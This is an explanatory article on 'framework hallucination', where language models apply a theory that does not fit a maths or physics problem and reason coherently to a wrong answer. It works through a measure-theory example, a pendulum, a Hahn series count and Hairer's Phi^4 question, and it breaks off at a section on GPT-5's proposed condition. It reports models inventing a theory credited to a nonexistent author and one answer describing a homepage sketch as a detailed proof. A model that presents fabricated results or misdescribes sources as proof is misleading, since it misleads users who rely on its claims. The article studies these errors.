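# Framework hallucination: how language models apply theories that do not fit in mathematics and physics

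## What is framework hallucination?

Framework hallucination is an error in which a language model applies a theory that does not fit the problem and then reasons coherently within that theory, usually to a wrong result. A framework here means a body of definitions, theorems and methods used together on one class of problems. Examples include perturbation theory in physics, which treats a hard system as a small change to an easy one, and the theory of Gaussian measures in probability. Every framework has applicability conditions, which a problem must meet for the framework's results to hold. When a problem fails these conditions, a model can do the algebra correctly within the framework and still get a wrong answer.

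The name dates from 2026, and there is no known count of how often current models make this error. Researchers have published a few worked cases and counts of broader error categories that overlap with it.

### A valid argument from a false premise

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. "All fish have lungs; a trout is a fish; so a trout has lungs" is valid and unsound. Framework hallucination has the same shape. Call the theory T, the problem P and the answer C:

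1. If P meets the conditions of T, then C.
2. P meets the conditions of T.
3. Therefore C.

The model's response contains pages of derivation to prove line 1, which may well be true. The error is in line 2, which the response often doesn't state. The derivation doesn't need line 2, so a reader who checks each step will find nothing wrong.

A small example comes from measure theory. For each positive integer n, let $f_n(x) = n$ when $0 < x < 1/n$, and $f_n(x) = 0$ everywhere else. The graph is a rectangle that grows taller and thinner as n rises. Its area is always $n \times 1/n = 1$, so the limit of the integrals is 1. For any fixed $x > 0$, the rectangle eventually lies entirely to the left of x, and $f_n(x)$ is 0 from then on. For $x \le 0$, $f_n(x)$ is always 0. The pointwise limit is therefore the zero function, whose integral is 0.

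Suppose a solver finds the limit of the integrals by moving the limit inside the integral, and cites the dominated convergence theorem. That theorem permits the exchange if the functions converge pointwise and a single function g, with a finite integral, satisfies $|f_n(x)| \le g(x)$ for every n and x. The solver gets 0, which is wrong. The theorem is real, but it doesn't apply here because no such g exists. Between $1/(n+1)$ and $1/n$ the function $f_n$ has the value n, so g must be at least n there. That interval has length $1/(n(n+1))$, so it contributes at least $1/(n+1)$ to the integral of g. The sum $1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + \dots$ grows without bound, so the integral of g would be infinite.

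A correct answer would not have shown that the theorem applied, either. If the rectangles instead have height $n/\ln n$, starting from n = 2, their areas are $1/\ln n$, which shrink to 0. There is still no suitable g, because its integral would be at least the sum of $1/((n+1)\ln n)$, which also diverges. Using dominated convergence is therefore as unjustified as before, but it gives the correct limit, 0.

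In physics the standard classroom case is the pendulum. A weight on a light rigid rod 1 m long starts from rest at 150 degrees from its hanging position. Its angle obeys

$$\ddot\theta = -\frac{g}{L}\sin\theta .$$

For small angles, $\sin\theta$ is close to $\theta$. Replacing $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$ gives the equation for simple harmonic motion, whose period $2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$ is about 2.0 s for any starting angle. At 150 degrees, or 2.62 radians, $\sin\theta$ is only 0.5, so the restoring force in the simplified equation is more than five times too strong at release. The exact period is $4\sqrt{L/g}\,K(\sin(\theta_0/2))$, or about 3.5 s, where $\theta_0$ is the starting angle and $K$ is the complete elliptic integral of the first kind.

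The pendulum differs from the rectangles because the conditions on a physical approximation are often a matter of degree, whereas a theorem's hypotheses either hold or fail. At an amplitude of 10 degrees, the small-angle formula gives a period that is off by about 0.2%, and few people would object to using it. We therefore have to know how accurate the answer needs to be before we can call a physical framework inapplicable.

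### Where the term comes from

In framework hallucination, language models "invent inapplicable theoretical frameworks and reason coherently within them", according to *Where Deduction Breaks Down*, the paper that introduced the term at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). It is one of two main failure modes that the paper identifies from case studies annotated by experts. In the other, models cite theorems that do not exist, complete with false author names and theorem numbers. The paper also introduced MILLENNIUM-BENCH, a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) of research-level mathematics, on which the strongest of five models solved at most 24% of the problems in a single attempt.

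Taken literally, "invent" would limit the term to theories that exist only in the model's response. That reading is too narrow. Garre, Knutsen and colleagues (2026), in *RIEMANN-BENCH*, a benchmark paper from the data company Surge AI, describe what looks like the same pattern as a substitution: models "may substitute a superficially related but inapplicable framework" and then fabricate results to complete the argument. The one case they work through, a problem about Hahn series, does involve a made-up theory, but a "superficially related" framework could just as well be a real one. (The models they tested all scored below 10%, whereas the top entry on the current leaderboard, Surge AI's *Riemann-bench*, stands at 74.4%, so the observation comes from older systems.)

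Surge AI's *Millenium-Bench*, a leaderboard whose name is one letter short of the ICLR benchmark's, includes the same Hahn series problem. The two papers probably draw on overlapping material, so it would be a mistake to treat them as independent evidence.

The better reason for the wider reading is that line 2 of the schema is false whether T is a textbook theory applied where it doesn't fit or a theory that nobody has ever written down. An invented theory adds a second defect, since line 1 then also relies on made-up results. This makes the error easier to find, because a reader can search for the theory and find nothing. A search for dominated convergence turns up hundreds of correct textbooks, so it doesn't reveal that the theory has been misapplied.

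### Neighbouring errors, and how they combine

A calculation slip is a mistake in carrying out a suitable method. For example, someone might correctly use the elliptic integral for the pendulum but misread its value. Repeating the calculation will expose that slip, but it won't expose the mistake of using the small-angle formula, which gives 2.0 s every time.

A fabricated theorem is a nonexistent result that the model cites or states as known. A model can fabricate a theorem while using the right theory, as when a proof needs a lemma and the model supplies a false one with a plausible attribution. Conversely, the dominated convergence example involves no fabrication.

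Premise smuggling is closer to framework hallucination. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) uses the term for a non-trivial claim that a model asserts without proof or citation, typically worded to sound like background knowledge. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee started from the post-mortems of First Proof, a set of ten questions that mathematicians took from their own research, and then generated eight proofs on three of those questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-tier Google model. All eight proofs contained at least one smuggled premise on which the argument depended, and none contained a confirmed fabricated citation. Eight proofs from one model are a very small sample, but they show that a model can smuggle premises without fabricating citations.

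Most framework hallucinations probably contain premise smuggling, because a model can easily assume line 2 of the schema without defending it. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee recognise an implicit variety of smuggling, in which the model applies a real theorem outside its hypotheses without a telltale phrase such as "it is well known". One proof they discuss applied an integral formula of Jacquet, Piatetski-Shapiro and Shalika to an integrand with an extra twist, although the theorem covers only the untwisted case and the question was about the twist. Each error can also occur without the other. A model can slip a false lemma into a proof whose framework is right, or use the wrong framework after arguing openly, but badly, that its conditions hold.

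Framework hallucination also differs from answering a different question, which Banerjee and Bhattacharjee call silent problem reformulation. In some First Proof runs, the question specified "interpolation" versions of certain polynomials, but the model worked with the ordinary versions, for which the problem is already solved. There the model changed the problem to fit a known theory, whereas in a framework hallucination it leaves the problem unchanged and applies a theory that doesn't fit. It can be impossible to tell from the text alone which of these happened. For example, a response that gives 2.0 s for the pendulum and never mentions the 150 degrees again fits either description.

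One response can contain several of these errors at once. For example, a model might apply the wrong theory, fabricate a theorem to fill the gap between the theory and the problem, and then reinterpret the problem's constraints as definitions within the theory, so that it ends up answering a different question. The Hahn series response went roughly this way. In such a case, it matters which error caused the others. Removing the false citation from that response would have left a gap in an argument that still used the wrong theory.

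### Other names for overlapping errors

Several evaluations have categories that partly overlap with framework hallucination. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, a benchmark of university-level proofs, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) put theorem misapplication under "assumption errors", together with unsupported premises. A separate category, "strategy-level errors", covers proofs that pursue the wrong objective or misread the problem. A framework hallucination that involves one misapplied theorem is an assumption error, but if the entire proof relies on an unsuitable theory, a grader could reasonably call it a strategy-level error.

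*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the label "hidden assumption" for applying theorems or operations without first establishing or stating their hypotheses. One of its examples is exchanging a limit and an integral without proving uniform convergence, which is nearly the rectangle example above. The category is broader than framework hallucination because it also includes proofs that skip the check when the hypotheses do hold. Such a proof uses a framework that fits, and one more paragraph would close its gap.

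*LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) defines a strong-prior error in quantum field theory as one where a familiar textbook result overrides the information in the problem or the model's own derivation. Some of these errors are far from framework hallucination. For example, a response that uses the textbook sign convention instead of the one stipulated in the problem still applies the right theory. Others are very close to it, such as abandoning a correct calculation for a remembered formula that does not apply.

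None of that paper's error categories can stand in for a count of framework hallucinations, because its sorting rules would split them between two categories. Under these rules, the model grader (a language model that classifies the answers) should choose "strong-prior" whenever something familiar has displaced what the problem specified, and "conceptual" only for wrong physics or a wrong method with no familiar result behind it. A framework hallucination built on a famous theory would therefore be classified as strong-prior, while one built on an obscure or invented theory would be classified as conceptual, along with other misunderstandings of physics.

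### Is this just a wrong approach?

A sceptic can say that framework hallucination is just picking the wrong method, which people do constantly without anyone calling it hallucination. For example, Cauchy's 1821 textbook, on the usual reading, contains a proof that a convergent series of continuous functions has a continuous sum. Abel pointed out in 1826 that certain trigonometric series are exceptions, and mathematicians later repaired the theorem by requiring uniform convergence.

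The sceptic is right about the logic, because nothing in the schema is specific to machines. A student who reports 2.0 s for the pendulum has made the same mistake as a model that does.

A separate label is useful because it directs readers to compare the theory's conditions with the problem, which is the check that can reveal this error. Many wrong approaches fail visibly. For example, there are more unknowns than equations, or the answer comes out infinite. A framework hallucination produces a definite answer that passes the ordinary checks. Recomputing finds no mistakes, each inference follows from the one before, and if the theory is real, the citations are real too.

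*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an expert re-grading of physics benchmarks, concludes that knowing the relevant physics does not ensure that a model checks whether a result's conditions hold. In one problem, about an exploding projectile, all four of a model's attempts apply a centre-of-mass argument to the places where the fragments land.

The label can also mislead, because it sounds like it names the cause of the error. It only describes the kind of flaw in the argument, and two responses with the same kind of flaw may have quite different causes. When the error lies in the use of a single theorem, "theorem misapplication" is a plainer and better term. "Framework hallucination" is useful mainly when the whole argument relies on the wrong theory, so that correcting any one step would not fix it.

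### Is "hallucination" the right word?

Framework hallucination counts as hallucination under the loosest current definitions, but mainly because those definitions are so broad. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes hallucination as "plausible yet nonfactual content", in contrast to the medical sense of a sensory experience without an external stimulus. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability in applications of language models, defines it as fluent output that lacks support in the model's input, in retrieved documents or in the world. An unfounded assumption that a theory applies meets both definitions, but so does a confident arithmetic mistake, which hardly anyone would call a hallucination.

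*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) offers a stricter test. An evaluator first specifies a reference world, which determines what is true for the task, and a conflict policy, which determines which source takes precedence when two disagree. An output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim that the user can observe in it is false in that world. For a mathematics problem, the reference world would be accepted mathematics plus the problem statement, and the natural conflict policy would let the problem's own definitions override the textbook's.

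Under this test, the wording of a response can determine whether it counts as a hallucination. "The motion is simple harmonic, so the period is 2.0 s" counts because it makes a false claim about the pendulum. "For small oscillations the period would be 2.0 s" doesn't count because it is true, although it fails to answer the question. Liu and colleagues want evaluators to preserve hedges of roughly this kind when they break a text into claims.

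The test is harder to apply when line 2 of the schema goes unstated. Liu and colleagues sometimes refer to claims that an output expresses and sometimes to claims that it implies, and a framework hallucination may only imply the false premise. They also distinguish hallucinations from planning errors, in which a model has a basically correct picture of the world but chooses a poor action. This distinction works well for a program that clicks buttons on a web page, where a belief about the page is separate from a click. It is harder to draw in mathematics, where the output consists entirely of claims. Choosing dominated convergence looks like a plan, but writing "by dominated convergence, the limit is 0" is already a false statement when the theorem does not apply.

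Other researchers have extended the word "hallucination" in a similar way. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to texts whose individual statements may be correct while the relations between them are wrong. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes the closest concept, "axiom hallucinations", in which a model claims that a sentence is an instance of a real axiom when it is not. Framework hallucination is the same mistake made with a whole theory instead of a single axiom.

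The word "hallucination" is defensible if it means that the supposed fit between theory and problem has no basis in fact. But it misleads anyone who concludes that the model must have made something up and that checking the sources would expose it. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee argue that giving a model verified literature would plausibly suppress fabricated citations but would not have addressed the failure in any of their eight proofs.

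## What does the error look like in a mathematical argument?

Researchers have published two mathematical cases in enough detail for a reader to find the step where the argument goes wrong. In Surge AI's Hahn series case, the model made up a theory and used it to count the wrong things. In the other case, a question about a random field from quantum physics, the model relied on standard probability theory. Its argument would have been correct in two dimensions, but the question was about three.

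### What the Hahn series problem asks

An ordinary power series in $t$ has whole-number exponents. A Hahn series can have any real exponents, as long as its set of exponents is well-ordered, meaning every non-empty subset has a least member. So $t^{1/2}+t^{2/3}+t^{3/4}+\dots$ is a Hahn series, whereas $t^{1/2}+t^{1/3}+t^{1/4}+\dots$ is not, because it has no smallest exponent. This rule makes multiplication possible because only finitely many pairs of terms contribute to any one coefficient of a product, as *Hahn series and Mahler equations* (2024) points out for rational exponents.

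Surge AI's problem uses series in powers of $t$ whose coefficients are all 0 or 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. Call the set of all these series $K$. Every non-zero series in $K$ has a reciprocal in $K$. Let $A$ be the set of series in $K$ with no negative exponents. Division can fail in $A$, because $t$ is in $A$ but $1/t$ is not. A module over $A$ is like a vector space, except that its scalars come from $A$. A submodule of $K$ is a set of series in $K$ that is closed under addition and under multiplication by elements of $A$.

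Each of these submodules is determined by the powers of $t$ it contains. Suppose that a submodule $V$ contains a series $f$ whose smallest exponent is $q$. Then $f = t^q u$, where $u$ begins with a nonzero constant term, so $1/u$ has no negative exponents and lies in $A$. Therefore $V$ contains $f \cdot (1/u) = t^q$, and multiplying $t^q$ by elements of $A$ gives every series whose exponents are all at least $q$. In particular, if $V$ contains one power of $t$, it contains all higher ones. The possible sets of exponents are therefore the empty set, the whole real line, and the half-lines that run upwards from some point, with or without that point. Each half-line cuts the real line into an upper part, whose powers of $t$ lie in $V$, and a lower part, whose powers do not.

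In the problem, a module is basic if it is a quotient $L/N$, where $L$ is a submodule of $K$ and $N$ is a smaller submodule of $L$. The exponents that belong to $L$ but not to $N$ form an interval. Multiplying by a power of $t$ shifts this interval without changing the module's structure, so only the interval's shape matters. A multibasic module is a direct sum of finitely many basic ones. We are given that this decomposition is unique, so we can treat a multibasic module $M$ as a finite list of intervals. The task is to count the lists that satisfy three conditions.

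### How the count comes to 1205

Surge AI outlines the solution without carrying out the count, but the interval picture makes the count fairly short. Conditions (i) and (ii) concern $\text{End}(M)$, the structure-preserving maps from $M$ to itself. They require

$$K \otimes \text{End}(M) = K \quad\text{and}\quad F \otimes \text{End}(M) = F,$$

where $F$ is the field with two elements and $\otimes$ is the tensor product. For a basic module, tensoring with $K$ gives $K$ if the interval extends upwards for ever, and 0 otherwise. Tensoring with $F$ gives $F$ if the interval has a lowest point, and 0 otherwise. Since $\text{End}(M)$ is itself a sum of basic modules, the two conditions say that exactly one of its pieces extends upwards for ever and exactly one has a lowest point. (One piece can do both.)

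The facts supplied with the problem, together with a standard duality, imply that every map between basic modules is multiplication by some series in $K$. This makes it easy to work out what each kind of interval contributes. Below, $I_{>0}$ is the set of series whose exponents are all positive, and $d$ is any positive length.

| Interval | Module | Maps to itself | Adds to (i) | Adds to (ii) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
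| whole line | $K$ | $K$ | 1 | 0 |
| $[0,\infty)$, $(0,\infty)$, $(-\infty,0)$, $(-\infty,0]$ | $A$, $I_{>0}$, $K/A$, $K/I_{>0}$ | $A$ in each case | 1 | 1 |
| a single point | $F$ | $F$ | 0 | 1 |
| $[0,d)$, $[0,d]$, $(0,d)$, $(0,d]$ | four modules for each $d$ | a bounded quotient of $A$ | 0 | 1 |

Both totals must equal 1. Either $M$ is one of the four half-lines, or it is $K$ together with one bounded interval (a single point counts as bounded). In the second case every map between the two parts is zero, so these maps add nothing to the totals.

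Condition (iii) defines a number for every real $r \ge 0$,

$$e_r = \dim_F\big(F \otimes I_r\,\text{Hom}(I_{>0}, M)\big),$$

where $I_r$ is the set of series with exponents at least $r$ and $\text{Hom}(I_{>0}, M)$ is the module of maps from $I_{>0}$ to $M$. As $r$ rises, $e_r$ may jump only at the integers from 29 to 328. For each of the four half-lines, $e_r$ is constant, so all four pass. Now take $K$ with a bounded interval of length $d$. The $K$ part contributes nothing to $e_r$. The maps from $I_{>0}$ to the bounded part form a module with interval $[0,d)$, whichever endpoints the original interval had. Multiplying by $I_r$ leaves $[r,d)$, which has a lowest point until $r$ reaches $d$ and is then empty. So $e_r$ drops from 1 to 0 at $r = d$, and $d$ must be one of the 300 permitted integers. If the bounded part is a single point, $e_r$ is always 0.

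The total is 4 half-lines, plus 1 module made of $K$ and a point, plus $4 \times 300$ modules made of $K$ and a longer interval. That is 1205, as Surge AI states. (This reads condition (iii) as permitting a jump at those integers. If it demanded a jump at all 300, no module would qualify, because none has more than one.)

### The theory of "generalized scales"

The model answered $2^{299}$, a 91-digit number. Garre and colleagues describe the response but do not print it or name the model, so the evidence is their account of a single response, which they call representative of a recurring pattern.

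By that account, the model recast the problem in a theory of "generalized scales". It treated conditions (i) and (ii) as defining a "basic scale" and condition (iii) as specifying the "support" of $M$. It then derived the answer from a nonexistent classification theorem, which it attributed to "M. Getz".

Reading (i) and (ii) as a definition is a serious mistake, because they are the conditions that limit $M$ to at most two intervals. Without them, it could contain any number. The misreading of (iii) involves a real term from the theory of Hahn series, where the support of a series is the set of exponents that occur in it. But a module such as $M$ has no support in this sense, and condition (iii) is about where $e_r$ jumps. A reader would expect the words "basic" and "support" in a solution to this problem, which may be why the invented theory looked related to it.

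Garre and colleagues don't explain where the exponent 299 came from, but it is the difference between 328 and 29. If a theorem said that each module corresponds to a choice of support, and there were 299 exponents to include or leave out, the right count would be $2^{299}$, the number of subsets of a set with 299 members. This is a guess at the reasoning, and it also assumes that the model either fixed one of the choices or miscounted, because there are 300 integers from 29 to 328. A list of at most two intervals doesn't allow 299 independent choices, so on this reading the last step is sound combinatorics applied to objects that the problem never mentions.

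We can't say precisely which applicability condition failed, because the theory is invented. Someone would have to define a generalized scale before anyone could check whether these modules are examples. At most, we can say that the model needed a correspondence between its modules and subsets of exponents, or something equally strong, and that the actual modules have no such correspondence. The model didn't need an outside theory, because the problem statement defined all the special modules and supplied the main facts about them, including the formula for tensor products.

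### How First Proof's authors reviewed the answers

The second case comes from *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), which poses ten questions from its authors' unpublished research, each with a known proof of about five pages or less. The eleven authors are mathematicians from several fields, and each contributed at most one question. They encrypted their proofs so that models could not find the official solutions online, published the questions, and released the proofs about a week later, on 13 February 2026.

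Before choosing the ten, they tried roughly 20 questions on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 Pro, and on GPT-5.2 Pro once it became available. One of their criteria was that a model could restate the question in its own words before answering, so a wrong answer is less likely to have come from misunderstanding the question.

On 4 and 5 February the team put the final questions to Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. One prompt asked for a complete and rigorous answer that met the standards of the mathematical literature, and a second added an instruction not to search the web. Each question's author then commented on the best answers. There were no marks or formal grading scheme, and *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), the paper on the follow-up round, describes the original exercise as an informal experiment. The comments are good evidence of what went wrong in particular answers, because each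 was written by someone who had solved the problem, but they don't show how common any error is.

The best public models solved two of the ten questions in these internal tests (Howlett, 2026, *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*). Systems run by OpenAI and Google did better, and together may have solved eight, at least in part. In June, the best system in the follow-up round got six or seven of ten new questions basically right (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). Newer systems have overtaken the models that made the errors described below.

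### Can anyone tell that the field has moved?

Martin Hairer's question for First Proof concerns a random field in three dimensions. He asks whether adding a fixed smooth function $\psi$, not identically zero, to each random outcome $u$ gives a field with the same possible and impossible events as the original.

Two probability measures are equivalent if they assign probability zero to the same events. They are mutually singular if some event has probability 1 under one of them and probability 0 under the other. For example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time give equivalent measures on a thousand tosses, because every sequence of heads and tails is possible with either coin. On infinitely many tosses the measures are mutually singular, because the long-run proportion of heads identifies the coin with certainty. A random field also involves infinitely many random numbers,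 so a shift that cannot be detected with certainty from finitely many of them may be detectable with certainty from the whole field.

The simplest such field is the Gaussian free field. On a torus, which is a box with opposite faces joined, we can write it as a sum of waves with independent normal coefficients. Up to constants, the coefficient of a wave with frequency $k$ has variance $1/(1+|k|^2)$. In two or more dimensions these variances add up to infinity, so the field has no value at a point. We can only average it against a smooth function. Mathematicians call such an object a distribution.

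For Gaussian measures, the Cameron–Martin theorem gives an exact test of whether a shift is detectable. Suppose that the shift adds $h_k$ to the coefficient with frequency $k$. For the free field, the original and shifted measures are equivalent if

$$\sum_k (1+|k|^2)\,h_k^2 < \infty,$$

and mutually singular if the sum is infinite. Each term compares the square of the shift with the variance of the coefficient that it changes. The coefficients of a smooth function shrink faster than any power of $|k|$, so the sum is finite in every dimension. Nobody can detect a smooth shift of the free field with certainty.

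Hairer's question is about a different measure, the $\Phi^4$ measure, in which the field interacts with itself. Formally, we get it from the free field by giving each outcome $\varphi$ an extra weight of $\exp(-\tfrac14\int\varphi^4)$. Since $\varphi$ has no value at a point, $\varphi^4$ is infinite, and the formula only makes sense after subtracting infinite terms, which is called renormalisation.

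Write $\mu$ for the $\Phi^4$ measure and $\nu$ for the free field measure. Hairer reports that a model took the equivalence of $\mu$ and $\nu$ as its premise and then correctly deduced that $\mu$ is equivalent to its shift. The deduction can be written in four lines:

1. $\mu$ is equivalent to $\nu$.
2. $\nu$ is equivalent to its shift by $\psi$, by the Cameron–Martin theorem.
3. The shift of $\nu$ is equivalent to the shift of $\mu$, because of line 1.
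4. Therefore $\mu$ is equivalent to its shift.

Line 2 is true in every dimension. Line 3 follows from line 1, because shifting both measures by the same function preserves equivalence. Only line 1 is false in three dimensions. Line 1 is also the applicability condition, because the Cameron–Martin theorem is about Gaussian measures, $\mu$ is not Gaussian, and the argument relates $\mu$ to a Gaussian measure only through line 1. The correct answer is that $\mu$ and its shift are mutually singular.

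### Why the argument works in two dimensions

In two dimensions all four lines are correct. We can see why the dimension matters by asking how large the renormalised quartic term is.

Let $c_1$ be the mean of $\varphi(x)^2$ under the free field, which is infinite unless we cut off the high frequencies. Replacing $\varphi^4$ with $\varphi^4 - 6c_1\varphi^2 + 3c_1^2$ removes the leading infinities. The variance of this renormalised quartic term is proportional to the integral of $G^4$, where $G(x-y)$ is the covariance of the free field at the points $x$ and $y$. In two dimensions, $G(x)$ grows only logarithmically as $x$ approaches zero, so the integral is finite. The exponent in the weight is therefore finite with probability 1, and Edward Nelson proved in the 1960s that the weight has a finite mean. Reweighting $\nu$ with positive, finite weights does not change its null events, so line 1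 holds.

In $d$ dimensions, with $d$ above 2, $G(x)$ grows like $|x|^{-(d-2)}$. The integral of $G^4$ is finite near zero only if

$$4(d-2) < d, \quad\text{that is,}\quad d < \tfrac{8}{3}.$$

Dimension three is above this threshold, so the weight no longer makes sense. *Singularity of solutions to singular SPDEs* (Hairer, Kusuoka and Nagoji, 2024) proves that $\mu$ and $\nu$ are mutually singular, which an infinite variance alone doesn't prove. Hairer traces the observation to work James Glimm published in 1968. The same threshold of 8/3 appears in *Energy field of critical Ising model and examples of singular fields* (2025), for a simplified "hierarchical" version of the field in which the dimension can be fractional.

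Correcting line 1 doesn't settle the question. When we shift $\varphi$ by $\psi$, the quartic terms in the two weights cancel, and the most irregular term left is the cubic one, $\int\psi\varphi^3$. After the usual subtraction, its variance depends on the integral of $G^3$, which is finite near zero if $3(d-2) < d$, or $d < 3$. This agrees with Hairer's statement that three is the borderline dimension for the shift question. Mathematicians can make sense of non-integer dimensions, and between 8/3 and 3, $\mu$ is singular with respect to the free field but equivalent to its own smooth shifts. The model's argument would give the right answer there from a false premise. At exactly three dimensions the integral diverges logarithmically, and it takes a finer argument to determine whether $\mu$ is equivalent to its shifts.

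### The extra renormalisation term

That finer argument depends on a term that does not arise in two dimensions. The quadratic correction to the exponent is $\tfrac{C}{2}\int\varphi^2$. In two dimensions $C = 3c_1$, which comes from the subtraction above. In three dimensions

$$C = 3c_1 - 9c_2,$$

where $c_2$ is a second constant that grows like the logarithm of the frequency cutoff. The interaction makes this term necessary. In a purely Gaussian calculation we would never meet it.

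Hairer first gives a heuristic. Comparing the shifted weight with the original one produces, among other terms,

$$\tfrac12\psi^2(3\varphi^2 - C) = \tfrac32\psi^2(\varphi^2 - c_1) + \tfrac92 c_2\psi^2 .$$

The part with $\varphi^2 - c_1$ should behave well. The remaining part, $\tfrac92 c_2\int\psi^2$, goes to infinity as we remove the cutoff, which suggests that the measures are mutually singular. He warns that this is not a proof. The argument assumes that the renormalised cube $\varphi^3 - C\varphi$ makes sense as a random distribution, which it doesn't in three dimensions. Also, a sequence of measures can converge even when the logarithms of their densities do not.

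His actual proof constructs a test that tells the two fields apart. For each $N$, remove all frequencies above $N$ from the field $u$ to get $u_N$. Let $c_N$ and $c_{N,2}$ be the values of the two constants at that cutoff, and compute

$$Q_N(u) = \frac{1}{(\log N)^{3/4}}\int \psi\,\big(u_N^3 - 3c_N u_N + 9c_{N,2}\,u_N\big)\,dx .$$

If $u$ is drawn from the original measure, $Q_N(u)$ tends to 0 with probability 1 as $N$ runs through the powers of 2. The typical fluctuations of the integral are of order $\sqrt{\log N}$, so dividing by $(\log N)^{3/4}$ makes them tend to 0. Any power between 1/2 and 1 would work in place of 3/4.

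Now replace $u$ with $u+\psi$. Expanding the cube gives several extra terms that stay bounded and so vanish after the division. But the last part of the bracket also gains $9c_{N,2}\,\psi_N$, where $\psi_N$ is $\psi$ with the same frequencies removed. In the original field, $9c_{N,2}\,u_N$ cancels a divergence in the renormalised cube, but there is no matching divergence to cancel $9c_{N,2}\,\psi_N$. Since $c_{N,2}$ grows at least as fast as $\log N$, this contribution to $Q_N$ grows at least like $(\log N)^{1/4}$. So the event "$Q_N$ tends to 0" has probability 1 for the original field and probability 0 for the shifted one.

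### What the models wrote

Hairer doesn't say in his comments which of the two models asserted the false premise, or how often. He does report that an answer from GPT-Pro quoted a note on his homepage and described it as containing a detailed proof. The note exists, but it contains only a very short sketch. Misdescribing a source is not a framework hallucination, so the tests on this one question produced two different kinds of failure.

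The phrase people are most likely to associate with this case comes from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee asked it the question three times, and one response called the equivalence of $\mu$ and $\nu$ "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", the branch of mathematics that constructs quantum fields rigorously. Their paper also attributes the phrase to the model in First Proof's own tests, but Hairer's comments do not contain it. The description would have been fair for the two-dimensional field.

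All three Gemini responses concluded that the shifted measure is equivalent to the original, although the other two did not assert line 1. One of those two said it was standard that the renormalised cube gives finite values when averaged against smooth functions, which is false in three dimensions because the integral of $G^3$ diverges. The other expanded the renormalised powers of $u+\psi$ using ordinary algebra and so missed the change in the counterterms. Each of these steps is valid in two dimensions. Correcting one of them would not have led to the right answer, because the argument would still have lacked the extra renormalisation term.

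### An invented theory and a real one

In the Hahn series case, nothing usable remains once the false material is removed, because the count depends on the classification theorem, which depends on generalized scales. The $\Phi^4$ argument is a correct proof of a different statement. If we change "three" to "two" in the question, every line is correct, so a specialist who checked the argument against the more familiar case would find that it works.

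The mistakes also differ in how precisely we can state them. Line 1 of the $\Phi^4$ argument is a definite claim about two measures, and mathematicians have proved it false. No one can disprove a claim about generalized scales until someone defines them.

The $\Phi^4$ case is a framework hallucination because its false premise, line 1, lets the argument apply Gaussian theory to a non-Gaussian measure. The other three steps are good, and Banerjee and Bhattacharjee classify the case as premise smuggling, which is also correct. Line 1 is a stronger claim than the one Hairer asked about. Anyone who knew it to be true could have settled his question in a few lines, which would have made the question an odd choice for a test of research-level mathematics.

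## What does it look like in physics research?

*Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper in *Physics Letters B*, is a well-documented possible example of framework hallucination in physics. In it, Stephen Hsu, a theoretical physicist at Michigan State University, asks when a nonlinear version of quantum mechanics would conflict with relativity. He credits the paper's main idea to GPT-5, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. That December, Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, objected that the idea tests for the wrong property. Later critics also think the paper contains a mistake, but they disagree with Oppenheim about where it is.

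### When would nonlinear quantum mechanics conflict with relativity?

In quantum mechanics, an operator called the Hamiltonian determines how the state of a system changes with time. The standard theory uses the same Hamiltonian whatever the state is. This makes the theory linear, which means that the sum of two states evolves into the sum of what each would have become alone. In 1989 Steven Weinberg proposed a family of nonlinear theories, in which the Hamiltonian depends on the state. A simple way to get one is to add a term $\lambda\langle O\rangle O$ to the Hamiltonian, where $O$ is the operator for some measurable quantity, $\langle O\rangle$ is the average value of that quantity in the current state, and $\lambda$ is a constant.

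Nicolas Gisin in 1990 and Joseph Polchinski in 1991 showed that theories like Weinberg's let people send signals faster than light. Three decades later, Kaplan and Rajendran proposed a nonlinear quantum field theory that they say avoids this problem. In their model, the extra term at a point depends only on averages in the point's past light cone, which contains the events that could have influenced it without anything travelling faster than light. In *AI's First Physics Paper*, the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri reports finding no published demonstration that this model violates causality. He therefore considers finding a criterion that would rule out such models a valid open problem.

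### The Tomonaga–Schwinger equation

Observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, so there are many ways to slice spacetime into successive moments. In a relativistic theory, the predictions must not depend on the slicing. The Tomonaga–Schwinger equation is useful for checking this because it moves a slice forward at one place at a time:

$$i\hbar\,\frac{\delta}{\delta\sigma(x)}\,|\Psi,\Sigma\rangle = \mathcal{H}(x)\,|\Psi,\Sigma\rangle .$$

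Here $\Sigma$ is the slice and $|\Psi,\Sigma\rangle$ is the state on it. The derivative on the left measures how the state changes when we push the slice forward slightly, and only near the point $x$. The Hamiltonian density $\mathcal{H}(x)$ is the contribution of $x$ to the total Hamiltonian.

Take two points $x$ and $y$ so far apart that light cannot get from one to the other (physicists call them spacelike separated). We can push the slice forward at $x$ and then at $y$, or in the opposite order. We end with the same slice either way, so we must also end with the same state. This requirement is the integrability condition. For small bumps, the difference between the two results is proportional to

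$$[\mathcal{H}(x),\mathcal{H}(y)] = \mathcal{H}(x)\mathcal{H}(y)-\mathcal{H}(y)\mathcal{H}(x),$$

so this expression, the commutator, has to be zero. The general rule that operators at spacelike separated points commute is called microcausality. In ordinary local field theory the two conditions are equivalent, as *Noncommutative Time in Quantum Field Theory* (2011) points out.

### The condition GPT-5 proposed

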